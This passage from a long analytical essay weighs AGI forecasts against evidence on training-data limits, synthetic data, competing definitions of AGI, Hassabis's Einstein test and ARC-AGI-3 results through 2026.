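| 100 trillion tokens | 5 trillion parameters | 3 × 10^27 | 6 times | Second half of 2026 |
| 300 trillion tokens | 15 trillion parameters | 2.7 × 10^28 | 54 times | Around the start of 2028 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | 50 trillion parameters | 3 × 10^29 | 600 times | Mid-2029 |

The dates are close together even though the estimates of the stock of text differ by a factor of ten. Villalobos and colleagues also give 2028 as the median year in which a single training run would use all the text, with an 80 percent range of 2026 to 2032.

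Outsiders cannot tell exactly how close the leading models of 2026 are to this limit, because most developers disclose neither their compute nor their data. Epoch AI infers the compute of many models from their test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. If the fivefold trend has held since Grok 4, the largest training run of late 2026 took about 5 × 10^27 operations.

Developers may have less room than the table suggests, because they often "overtrain". They train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, since a smaller model is cheaper to run for customers. At 100 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a model with only 3 trillion parameters, which takes 5.4 × 10^27 operations to train. Developers who train this way may be reaching the limit about now.

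Progress would not stop there, however. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, give a clear account of the formula behind the Chinchilla rule, which predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the error no model can remove, because the next word in a text is never fully predictable. The second term is the error from having too small a model, and the third is the error from having too little text. When the text runs out, the third term stops falling, but developers can still reduce the second by making the model larger. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that, with the stock fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models could deliver as much improvement as a hundredfold increase in compute would with unlimited text. After that the gains would level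 off. A hundredfold increase takes almost three years at the current rate, so if the text runs short in 2028, the plateau would arrive in about 2031 at the earliest. This is only a toy model, but on these figures a shortage of text would not by itself stop progress before the end of Hassabis's range.

Other sources of human text are less promising. Social media and messaging apps hold a lot of it, but adding all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and seriously violate users' privacy. Paying people to write more is hardly practical either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars.

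### Getting more from the same text

More text does not guarantee a better model. The newsletter Transformer reported in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that Grok 4 had been trained on more data than any earlier model, yet people who assessed it did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some suspected xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in training methods.

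Researchers have been looking for methods that would help most when text is scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note that each year the amount of text on the web grows by about 3 percent, while the compute spent on pre-training, the first stage of training, grows fourfold. To imitate a future shortage, they trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. With the usual methods, going through the text too many times made the model worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The larger models were overfitting, or memorising their training text instead of learning patterns that hold in other text.

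Kim and colleagues used up to 30 times the usual "weight decay", which shrinks the weights throughout training to make memorisation harder. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the usual methods would need about five times as much text to match the result. A fivefold saving at full scale would raise the compute limit 25-fold, enough for two more years of growth. But they used 200 million tokens, less than a millionth of the 300 trillion at full scale, and their evidence that the saving persists with more text is extrapolated.

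Lovelace and colleagues are more cautious about repetition. They trained hundreds of models of up to a billion parameters, with as many as 16 passes over the same text, and found that overfitting does more damage when models are larger and datasets are smaller. The simplest version of their law adds a penalty of *P* × *R* × *N*/*U* to the Chinchilla formula, where *R* is the number of extra passes, *U* is the number of different tokens and *P* is a constant they measured. Their most detailed version, in which each extra pass does more harm than the one before, fits the results better.

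They then tested this law against the plain Chinchilla formula, which treats repeated text as new. For 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of computing, the Chinchilla formula gives a model of 700 million parameters trained for ten passes, while the new law gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The larger model had a perplexity of 17.7 and the smaller one 20.4. Epoch's allowance of up to five for repetition may therefore be a little too high for very large models. But strong weight decay reduced the penalty by about 70 percent, which supports Kim and colleagues' method.

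### Training on generated text

Developers can also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. NDTV called this obviously dangerous and reported Musk's warning that it makes models more likely to state falsehoods. The best-known evidence of danger is "model collapse", which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues described in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024). When they trained successive generations of models on the output of earlier ones, the output became increasingly uniform and unrealistic as the models lost information about the original human text.

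When models are trained on text generated by earlier models, rare facts and phrases disappear first. Suppose an unusual fact appears twice in a training set. If a model learns that frequency perfectly and generates a new set of the same size, there is still about a 14 percent chance that the new set omits the fact. A model trained on that set then can't learn the fact or reproduce it. Over many generations, more and more rare facts and phrases disappear this way.

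Model collapse is a real effect, but it depends on discarding the human text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original data, added each generation's output to it, and trained the next model on the growing mixture, and the models did not collapse. The web also accumulates text, since most old pages stay online and developers can keep their own copies, so the experiments that worried people in 2024 poorly matched what AI companies do.

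Developers who are short of text need synthetic data that improves their models as well as avoiding collapse. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models to find out when synthetic data helps. They had a language model rewrite web pages in clear, well-organised English or as questions and answers. Models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone, at least with large amounts of data. Rewritten text alone was no better than web text.

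Kang and colleagues also had a model write textbook chapters from scratch. Models trained only on these chapters did notably worse, and some mixtures of textbooks and web text showed the pattern that theories of collapse predict. So Padmanabhuni and Musk have a point about some generated text. Kang and colleagues also measured the speed-up from rewritten pages against unfiltered web pages. Rewriting cleans up messy pages, so developers who already filter their data carefully would probably gain less. The benefit also seemed to shrink in larger models.

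*It's All Training* went further and trained small models entirely on synthetic text. To make that text, models turned about 58,000 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and written-out reasoning. Each factual answer had to rest on a passage from an article, which limits the errors a model can introduce. A fifth of the questions called for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, so that the trained models would learn not to answer everything confidently.

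A model with 600 million parameters trained on this text scored 11 to 17 points higher than identical models trained on Wikipedia itself or on educational web documents. It came within five points of Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, a model of about the same size, after training on far less text. It did much worse on questions that require broad knowledge of the web, as one would expect given that its facts came from so few articles.

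The experiment is good evidence that developers can train a small model with much less human text than they used to need. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because the models that wrote the training text were themselves trained on web text, and some of their examples came from a leading LLM. The small model was catching up with existing models, whereas a laboratory with the best model in the world needs to surpass it, and training on rewritten Wikipedia articles is unlikely to be enough for that.

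### Learning from answers that a computer can check

Training by trial and error is a better way to make progress. The developer gives a model a verifiable task, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, software checks each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. The model writes all the text, but the checker adds new information about which attempts were right. The collapse experiments had no such checker, so mistakes passed from one generation to the next.

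The idea is older than chatbots. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, using the rules of the game to check the results, and its AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems from synthetic examples alone. This kind of training is also largely responsible for reasoning models, the first of which OpenAI released in September 2024. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmark results into a single capability index, reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since that release, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason in this way.

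Musk said human text had run out in 2024, and the fastest improvement on Epoch's index came afterwards. That is hard to reconcile with the expectation that progress would slow as the text ran out. The new mathematics of 2026 is even harder to explain as a rearrangement of the training text.

The remaining objection concerns tasks that no computer can check. Villalobos and colleagues wrote in 2024 that synthetic data had shown much promise in mathematics, programming and games, but that it was unclear whether this would carry over to areas where checking is harder. That doubt is still serious two years later. Programs can be tested automatically, but no test can determine whether a legal strategy is wise or a scientific question is worth asking, and the few people who can judge such things work slowly. Hassabis's definition of AGI includes coming up with important ideas of its own, so it covers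 some of the abilities that are hardest to train with synthetic data.

### Activity models and transformers

Padmanabhuni's objection about architecture confuses what a model predicts with how it is built. An activity model is defined as one that predicts people's actions, and a transformer is an architecture that can be used to predict words, images, proteins or movements. An activity model could therefore be a transformer. LeCun's JEPA video models, which learn how people and objects move, are transformers.

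LeCun's version of the objection, that text contains little about how people move and handle things, is more plausible. But it is an objection about data, as is Brooks's point about the lack of recorded touch.

Many researchers share Padmanabhuni's broader suspicion that current methods will not be enough. The most widely quoted evidence is a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published in March 2025 in a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of 475 respondents, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder reported that 67 percent of the respondents worked in universities and 53 percent in North America. The report's panel of 24 researchers listed what they thought was missing, including long-term planning, continual learning, a memory for particular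 events, and an understanding of cause and effect.

In a blunter comment quoted by TechSpot, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to the report, complained that companies had made vast investments in scaling without any comparable effort to understand what was going on.

The survey question had no date in it, so the result is not a forecast that AGI is far away, though it is often cited as one. A respondent could believe that scaling alone will fail and still expect AGI by 2030, if researchers make the other necessary advances in time. In May 2026 Hassabis still expected to need a couple more breakthroughs, so he might well have given the same answer as the 76 percent.

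The question also covered all current AI approaches, not only transformers, and it is hard to say what counted as "current" in early 2025, when reasoning models were about six months old. If training by trial and error on verifiable tasks counts as a new approach, the respondents may have been right that something new was needed, and part of it may already have arrived. If it counts as scaling up an old approach, the progress of 2026 is evidence against their view but does not refute it, since AGI has not arrived.

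François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize, a competition that tests how well AI systems handle unfamiliar puzzles, thinks the success of LLMs has slowed the field down. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024, he said that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", a remark that TechRadar ran in October 2026 in Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (2026). He argued that OpenAI had caused the leading laboratories to stop publishing their research, and that LLMs had drawn attention and money away from everything else.

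Both things happened, but nobody can check whether they delayed the field by five to ten years, because nobody knows what researchers would have discovered otherwise. The boom has also paid for computing and people that other approaches now use, and LeCun could hardly have raised a billion dollars for an alternative to LLMs without the investor enthusiasm for AI that LLMs created. Chollet's remark is about lost time, so a person could accept it and still think that LLMs, or something built on them, will reach AGI.

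The transformer has lasted well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal little about the design of their latest models, but Google described Gemini 2.5 in 2025 as a transformer, and there is no public sign that any of the three has since abandoned the design. Engineers have modified it a good deal. Many models now use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only part of the network. The largest model in *It's All Training*, for example, has 13 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion of them for any one token. Some developers have also replaced part of the attention mechanism with methods that need less computation, because standard attention makes four times as many comparisons when the input doubles in length.

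These changes mostly make transformers cheaper to train and run. The larger gains in ability since 2024 have come from new kinds of training, more computing at the time of answering, and better tools, while the underlying network has stayed much the same. This weakens the claim that the transformer is the obstacle. Continual learning may still need a different design, but an LLM's weights stop changing after training because developers choose to freeze them, not because the transformer requires it.

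So Padmanabhuni's objection about data has held up better than his objection about transformers. The supply of human text is limited, and the largest training runs will probably reach the limit before 2030. He was mostly wrong about the cause, since compute is outgrowing the supply of text whether or not generated pages spread across the web. The shortage is a weak reason to expect AGI later than Hassabis does, as long as models can keep learning from tasks that a computer can check. A shortage of data matters much more for skills such as handling objects, because people have never written most of that data down and robots have to collect it slowly in the real world.

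## What each forecaster means by AGI

The forecasters in the May coverage mean different things by AGI. Musk told Tangen that he meant AI "smarter than the smartest human", and Brooks told Malik that he meant a machine that does everything people do with their brains. Hassabis said at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that his definition had never changed. *DeepMind CEO: "AGI Must Surpass Human Intelligence"* (Asia Business Daily, 2026) quoted that definition as a system with "the full range of cognitive abilities that humans possess".

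Musk compares AGI with one very clever person but does not specify the tasks. A system that outperformed every living mathematician, lawyer and chemist might satisfy him even if it could not learn a new job over a month, an ability Hassabis would require. Brooks might reject a system that met either man's standard if it could not tie a shoelace, because people use their brains for that too.

Hassabis leaves it unclear whether his definition of AGI includes physical skills. At Stanford he recalled Garry Kasparov's chess matches against IBM's computer Deep Blue and said Kasparov's brain had impressed him more than the machine. Kasparov could match Deep Blue and also speak five languages, engage in politics and drive a car, according to McDowell's transcript. Driving is partly a physical skill, but "cognitive abilities" usually refers only to mental ones.

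Amodei avoids the term "AGI" and prefers "powerful AI" because he considers AGI overhyped, according to Briefly's *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?*, a summary of an article in The Atlantic. His standard, according to Kanchwala, is AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks". The second "almost" allows exceptions that Hassabis's "the full range" does not, so Amodei's forecast can be a year or two earlier than Hassabis's without contradicting it.

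Altman's usage has changed most. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) sets this definition beside the company's later claims. In January 2025 Altman was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. By August he was saying that the term was not useful, according to *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025). That December he said on the Big Technology Podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by", in the words of Windows Central.

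Altman then told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs. techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* quotes both remarks. The technology can't have changed much in those few days, so he must have understood the question differently each time.

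### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

LeCun objects to the phrase itself. On a podcast in December 2025 he said there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised. Humans deal well with the physical world and each other but are bad at many other things, including chess, at which a cheap computer beats all of them. In his view, they seem general to themselves because they cannot conceive of most of the problems they cannot solve.

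Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. He used "general" to mean that a system's architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines, a Turing machine being an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. He added that people had invented chess and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Musk posted that Hassabis was right.

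LeCun answered that the disagreement was "largely one of vocabulary", and concluded from a calculation that humans are "ridiculously specialized". The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible signals. A rule that turns signals into a yes or a no has to give an answer for each one, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules. A brain has about 10^14 connections. At 32 bits for each, a complete description of it takes 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so brains can implement at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different rules. The exponent in that number has 16 digits, while the exponent in the number of possible rules has more than 300,000.

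The arithmetic is right, but it would apply to any machine anyone could build. Nearly all of those rules are tables of random answers, and nobody needs a system that can learn them. If failing to cover them makes a mind specialised, then nothing is general. Hassabis's criterion is too easy to meet, because an ordinary laptop with enough memory can also run any computation, and no one would call it AGI for that reason. People want to know how wide a range of useful tasks a system can learn with a realistic amount of time and data, and neither man's argument measures that.

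LeCun expects machines to reach human level and dislikes only the name "AGI", so the exchange has little bearing on dates. His remark sounds like a denial that AGI is possible and is easy to quote as one.

### The Einstein test

Hassabis has one concrete test for original scientific thought, the part of AGI he thinks is furthest off. Reports differ on what the test requires. 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) describes a system with no knowledge from after 1901 that must derive special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time. 程 gives the same cut-off, attributes it to a February 2026 proposal, and says the system must also derive the results of Einstein's other 1905 papers.

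At the February 2026 summit, Hassabis proposed training a system "only on knowledge available up to 1911", according to the Asia Business Daily. The target was general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Kanchwala and 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a report that draws on the journal Nature, both describe this version. The earlier cut-off also came from Hassabis, who suggested 1900 on Lex Fridman's podcast in July 2025 and asked for both special and general relativity.

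The choice of year makes a large difference. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. He had also predicted that the Sun bends starlight, though his figure was about half the correct amount. Mathematicians had already worked out the geometry of curved space. A system with the 1911 library would therefore start with Einstein's guiding idea and have to find the equations, while a system with the 1901 library would have to find the idea as well.

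Anyone could also check the result of the 1911 version. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. A system that proposed new equations of gravity could use them to calculate that figure and the full bending of starlight, and the scorer would only need to compare the results with the measured values.

A fair trial would go roughly like this:

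1. Researchers gather text that they can show was printed before the cut-off, and train a model on it from scratch.
2. They teach it to reason with problems and graders that contain no later physics.
3. They ask an open question about what is wrong with current theory, without naming Mercury or light.
4. The system commits to one theory and derives predictions from it.

Each step is hard. 张 reports that Nick Levine, an independent computer scientist, and colleagues trained a model meant to know nothing from after 1930, and found that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Old documents carry wrong dates, and later material gets mixed in when libraries digitise them. Such leaks would give the model answers that the test requires it to work out itself.

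A subtler problem is that the questions put to a model can contain hints. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He then described to it the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the light quantum, but it did not develop the idea and mostly imitated the phrasing of old physics. Even a success would have been ambiguous, because Hla's questions gave away which curiosities mattered, which a person in 1899 did not know. Picking the best of many answers has the same flaw, since the person who picks already knows what a good one looks like.

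These failures are weak evidence about the best systems. Far less text survives from before 1900 than a leading model trains on today, and an independent researcher cannot match a large laboratory's computing power. A model trained on so little text might reason poorly about everything, including relativity. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, cannot take the test because its training text is full of material on relativity.

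Some people think current models would fail a perfect version too. In *LLMs can’t jump*, Zahavy (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, separates three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction finds a rule in many cases, and abduction invents an explanation that would account for the observations if it were true. Einstein had too few observations to reach general relativity by induction, and he could not deduce its axioms because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy concludes that an LLM could do the proofs but is "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump to the axioms, which a world model grounded in the senses might make possible.

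The account of Einstein is persuasive, but the word "structurally" is too strong. A system can also reach an explanation by proposing many and discarding those that fail, and nothing in an LLM's structure prevents it from proposing an unlikely one. Experiments can test whether it can pick out the right one. In one experiment, the economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. According to 张, the model produced a different law for each system, and all of them were wrong. Yet Mullainathan called an AI system's May 2026 disproof of an 80-year-old Paul Erdős conjecture real conceptual progress, because the system had introduced small new abstractions. He thought it still combined ideas from the existing literature.

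虎嗅网 makes a simpler argument that a model trained on text from before 1901 would never question absolute time, since everything it had read took it for granted. This gets the history wrong, because Ernst Mach had attacked Newton's absolute time in 1883, and Henri Poincaré asked in 1898 what it means to say that two distant events happen at once. Doubts about absolute time were already in print, and the hard part was seeing that they mattered.

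The test is strict for a definition of AGI. Almost everyone who has ever lived would fail it, so a machine with the abilities of a normal, gifted adult could fail too. Hassabis evidently means the range of what human brains have achieved, not what a typical one can do, which brings him much closer to Musk's "smartest human" than their wording suggests. He would also require a machine that passed to perform consistently. According to Mathrubhumi, he complained at the summit that systems which win medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad still make mistakes in elementary sums, and said that a true general intelligence "shouldn't have that kind of jaggedness". Because he expects both brilliance and consistency by 2030, his forecast is much bolder than "human-level AI by 2030".

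### Attempts to measure it

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and a large group of co-authors, including Gary Marcus, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence tests, each worth 10 percent: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed.

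GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. Both models got zero for storing long-term memories, since neither could keep what it learned from one conversation to the next in the way the test requires. Extending a line through the two scores to 100 would be a mistake, because the last ten points could take a month or twenty years. A model that was perfect at everything else would score 90 percent with no ability to form new memories, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare such a system to a person with amnesia. Giving each ability equal weight is also a convention, and nobody has shown that hearing matters exactly as much as reasoning.

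Google DeepMind's researchers have preferred to describe AI systems with a profile rather than a single number. In 2023 they proposed levels of AGI, from "emerging" to "superhuman", based on the share of skilled adults a system outperforms across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Their cognitive framework of March 2026 lists ten abilities, including attention, learning, reasoning, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). Researchers would give the same tasks to AI systems and a representative sample of adults, then report where each system falls in the human range for each ability. Google DeepMind published no scores with the framework. About half of the abilities did not yet have good tests, and Google offered prizes to outsiders who could write them.

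This design is better because a profile shows weaknesses that an average hides, but it sets a different standard from the one Hassabis uses in public. A system could beat most of a representative sample of people at all ten abilities and still be unable to derive general relativity, so it could meet the Google DeepMind researchers' standard without meeting Hassabis's.

### What OpenAI's leaders said in 2026

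Altman said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". If the singularity means AI that improves itself without much human help, the claim was premature. Axios noted in August that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure.

In a podcast interview released on 1 September, Sam Altman called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term". He also said it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that declaring its arrival would have no significance. The interview is Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, and Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported these remarks.

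Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, went further. He told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." He guessed that in a few years people would date AGI's arrival to about this time, perhaps to this model. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Brockman's most direct statement, "I think we're there", which came with an invitation to readers to decide for themselves.

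Brockman was speaking for himself. Franzen wrote that the company said Astra likely marked the onset of AGI, but Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reported that OpenAI was not officially calling it that. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, also presents the claim as Brockman's personal belief. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that AGI was no longer a trigger in any contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler (2026), *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Altman had also said "spiritual" when he took back his remark to Forbes. Under the earlier clause with Microsoft, using the term AGI could have commercial consequences. Without that clause, OpenAI's leaders could use it with almost none.

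Brockman defines AGI loosely. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called it "this blurry thing" and said that the single moment everyone would recognise had never come. He cares whether a system can learn from its user and adapt. He considers it a detail whether the system does this by changing its weights or by writing notes to itself in a file, and he is surprised by how well the notes have worked. Hendrycks and colleagues instead regard such aids as workarounds that hide a missing ability. Much of the dispute over whether AGI has arrived is about this disagreement. It is a practical matter as well as a verbal one, because notes may work well for remembering a user's preferences but badly for acquiring a skill.

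Earlier in the year, during the court case between Musk and OpenAI, Brockman put progress toward AGI at 80 percent but did not say what scale he was using (techyes, *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI*).

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI, wrote a few days after the launch that "AGI has arrived". 程 reports that he had already said on a podcast that AGI was here now, then put the chance of thousands of AI agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would eat his hat if Astra could do every trivial thing that an eight-year-old can. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose test of unfamiliar puzzles Brockman had cited, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

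### One system judged by each definition

GPT-6 Astra is a useful case because its makers disagree about it. It can operate a computer much as a person does, and it helped to improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the model scored 66 percent on the ARC puzzles with the standard software around it and 99.9 percent with extra tools, so its score on even a single test depends on the setup.

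| Definition | Does GPT-6 Astra meet it? | What the verdict turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Musk: smarter than the smartest human | Unclear | Yes in some fields, no in others, and Musk never said which count |
| Hassabis: the full range of human cognitive abilities | No | It does not keep learning as people do; in October he still put AGI two to three years away |
| Hassabis's Einstein test | Cannot take it | It has read about relativity |
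| Brooks: everything people do with their brains | No | Brains also guide hands and feet |
| Amodei: better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | Probably not | Which tasks count, and whether physical ones do |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Probably not | Much paid work is physical or depends on personal trust; the case is stronger for work done at a computer |
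| Brockman: can learn from its user and adapt | Arguably | Whether written notes count as learning |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: a well-educated adult's versatility | Probably not | Long-term memory |

Forlini paraphrases OpenAI's old definition as "all" economically valuable work, where the charter has "most". On the stricter wording Astra would fail without argument.

AI cannot meet a stricter definition of AGI before it meets a looser one that the stricter one includes, so forecasts with different dates can be compatible. Brockman's "AGI era" in 2026, Amodei's machine by early 2028 and Hassabis's October forecast of AGI between late 2028 and late 2029 run from the loosest standard to the strictest, so they could all be right. Musk's September forecast that AI will beat all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028 is also compatible with Hassabis's date if "fields" means bodies of knowledge and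 excludes the ability to keep learning on the job.

Altman's suggestion of superintelligence by 2028 is harder to reconcile with Hassabis's estimate, because superintelligence in the usual sense could not arrive before AGI. They could hardly both be right unless Altman means superhuman ability in some fields, such as mathematics. Musk announced in November 2026 that superintelligence had already arrived, which directly contradicts Hassabis if Musk meant the word in its usual sense.

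LeCun and Hassabis could both be right about 2030 if AGI is built around a world model and uses an LLM only for language, but not if scaled-up LLMs reach AGI with small additions. A shared definition of AGI would not remove that disagreement.

Brooks's figure of 300 years seems the furthest from Hassabis's estimate, partly because the two define AGI differently. A machine could have every mental ability Hassabis lists decades before a robot has human-like hands. Brooks also predicts that machines will not have a six-year-old's understanding before 2050, which conflicts with Hassabis's forecast because such understanding is a cognitive ability on any definition.

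## Whether current systems can solve unfamiliar problems and learn from experience

In May 2026 Oriol Vinyals took a position between Hassabis's and LeCun's. According to The Decoder, he thought current models were strong at code and mathematics and were becoming more general in their reasoning, but said they still could not learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. Vinyals co-leads Google's Gemini models and has a commercial interest in praising them, so his criticisms deserve some weight. His criticisms are also easier to check than LeCun's claim that LLMs are not intelligent. Since May, AI systems have produced breakthroughs in mathematics. They have also become much better at learning within a single task, though not at keeping what they learn.

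### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is the test closest to LeCun's criterion of solving new problems without prior training. It consists of 135 small video games. The foundation hired game developers to invent them and has published only 25.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a move means pressing one of five keys, undoing the last move or clicking on a square. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. In a game called cd82, for example, the player has to discover by trial and error that winning means turning a bucket and dipping it in paint to copy a pattern in the top left corner. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The player can rely only on very basic knowledge,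 like the fact that objects persist, fall and bounce. The first level of each game is easy enough to win by luck now and then, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

The score depends on the number of moves. If a system finishes a level in *a* moves and the human baseline is *h*, it scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a limit slightly above the human result. A system that needs 20 moves where people need 10 gets 25 percent, and one that needs 100 gets 1 percent. The squaring is meant to penalize blind trial and error. Later levels also count for more. In a six-level game, the last level is worth about 29 percent of the score and the first about 5 percent.

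At the launch, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2 percent, and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.1 percent. The foundation reported a human score of 100 percent.

That last figure is misleading. The foundation kept a game if at least two of about ten members of the public finished it on their first attempt. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it, so it leaves out those who got stuck. An online commenter, momom2, called the headline comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation had chosen its measure to produce the result it wanted.

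ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists how many people tried and finished each of the 25 public games, which are easier than the others. People finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent, and only 2 of 14 finished bp35. An average person would therefore score far below 100 percent.

A system that matched the human baseline on the first level of every game and then got stuck would score about 2 to 5 percent, depending on the number of levels. The models scored 0.5 percent, so they mostly failed even the introductory level or needed far more moves than a person.

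ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games in May. In one, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves on the theory that a click teleported its character. The theory was wrong but happened to work on that level. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered. GPT-5.5 treated another game as a version of Breakout, the brick-breaking arcade game. The models were fitting new situations to familiar ones and learning little from the results, much as LeCun and Vinyals said that month.

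### From under 1 percent to 100

The scores then rose extremely fast. The table gives results on 55 semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models and does not publish. In the standard set-up, every company's model runs with the same surrounding software. The other column shows results with the developer's own general settings for storing and summarising the model's earlier work.

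| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Developer's memory settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

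The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the foundation's annual results. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Forlini's news report on Astra gave the lower score as 66 percent and attributed the higher one to extra tools, but the foundation attributes the difference to how much of its earlier reasoning the model could keep.

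Astra is a general-purpose LLM, and its weights did not change while it played. It needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game. The foundation paid its testers about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they finished, so twenty minutes of a person's time cost around $30. By that comparison, Astra cost about ten times as much as a person. The cost matters because the foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but its score counts moves and not money or computing.

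In the standard runs, raising Astra's thinking effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6 percent to 62.7 percent and cut the cost from $48,000 to $26,000, because Astra wasted fewer moves.

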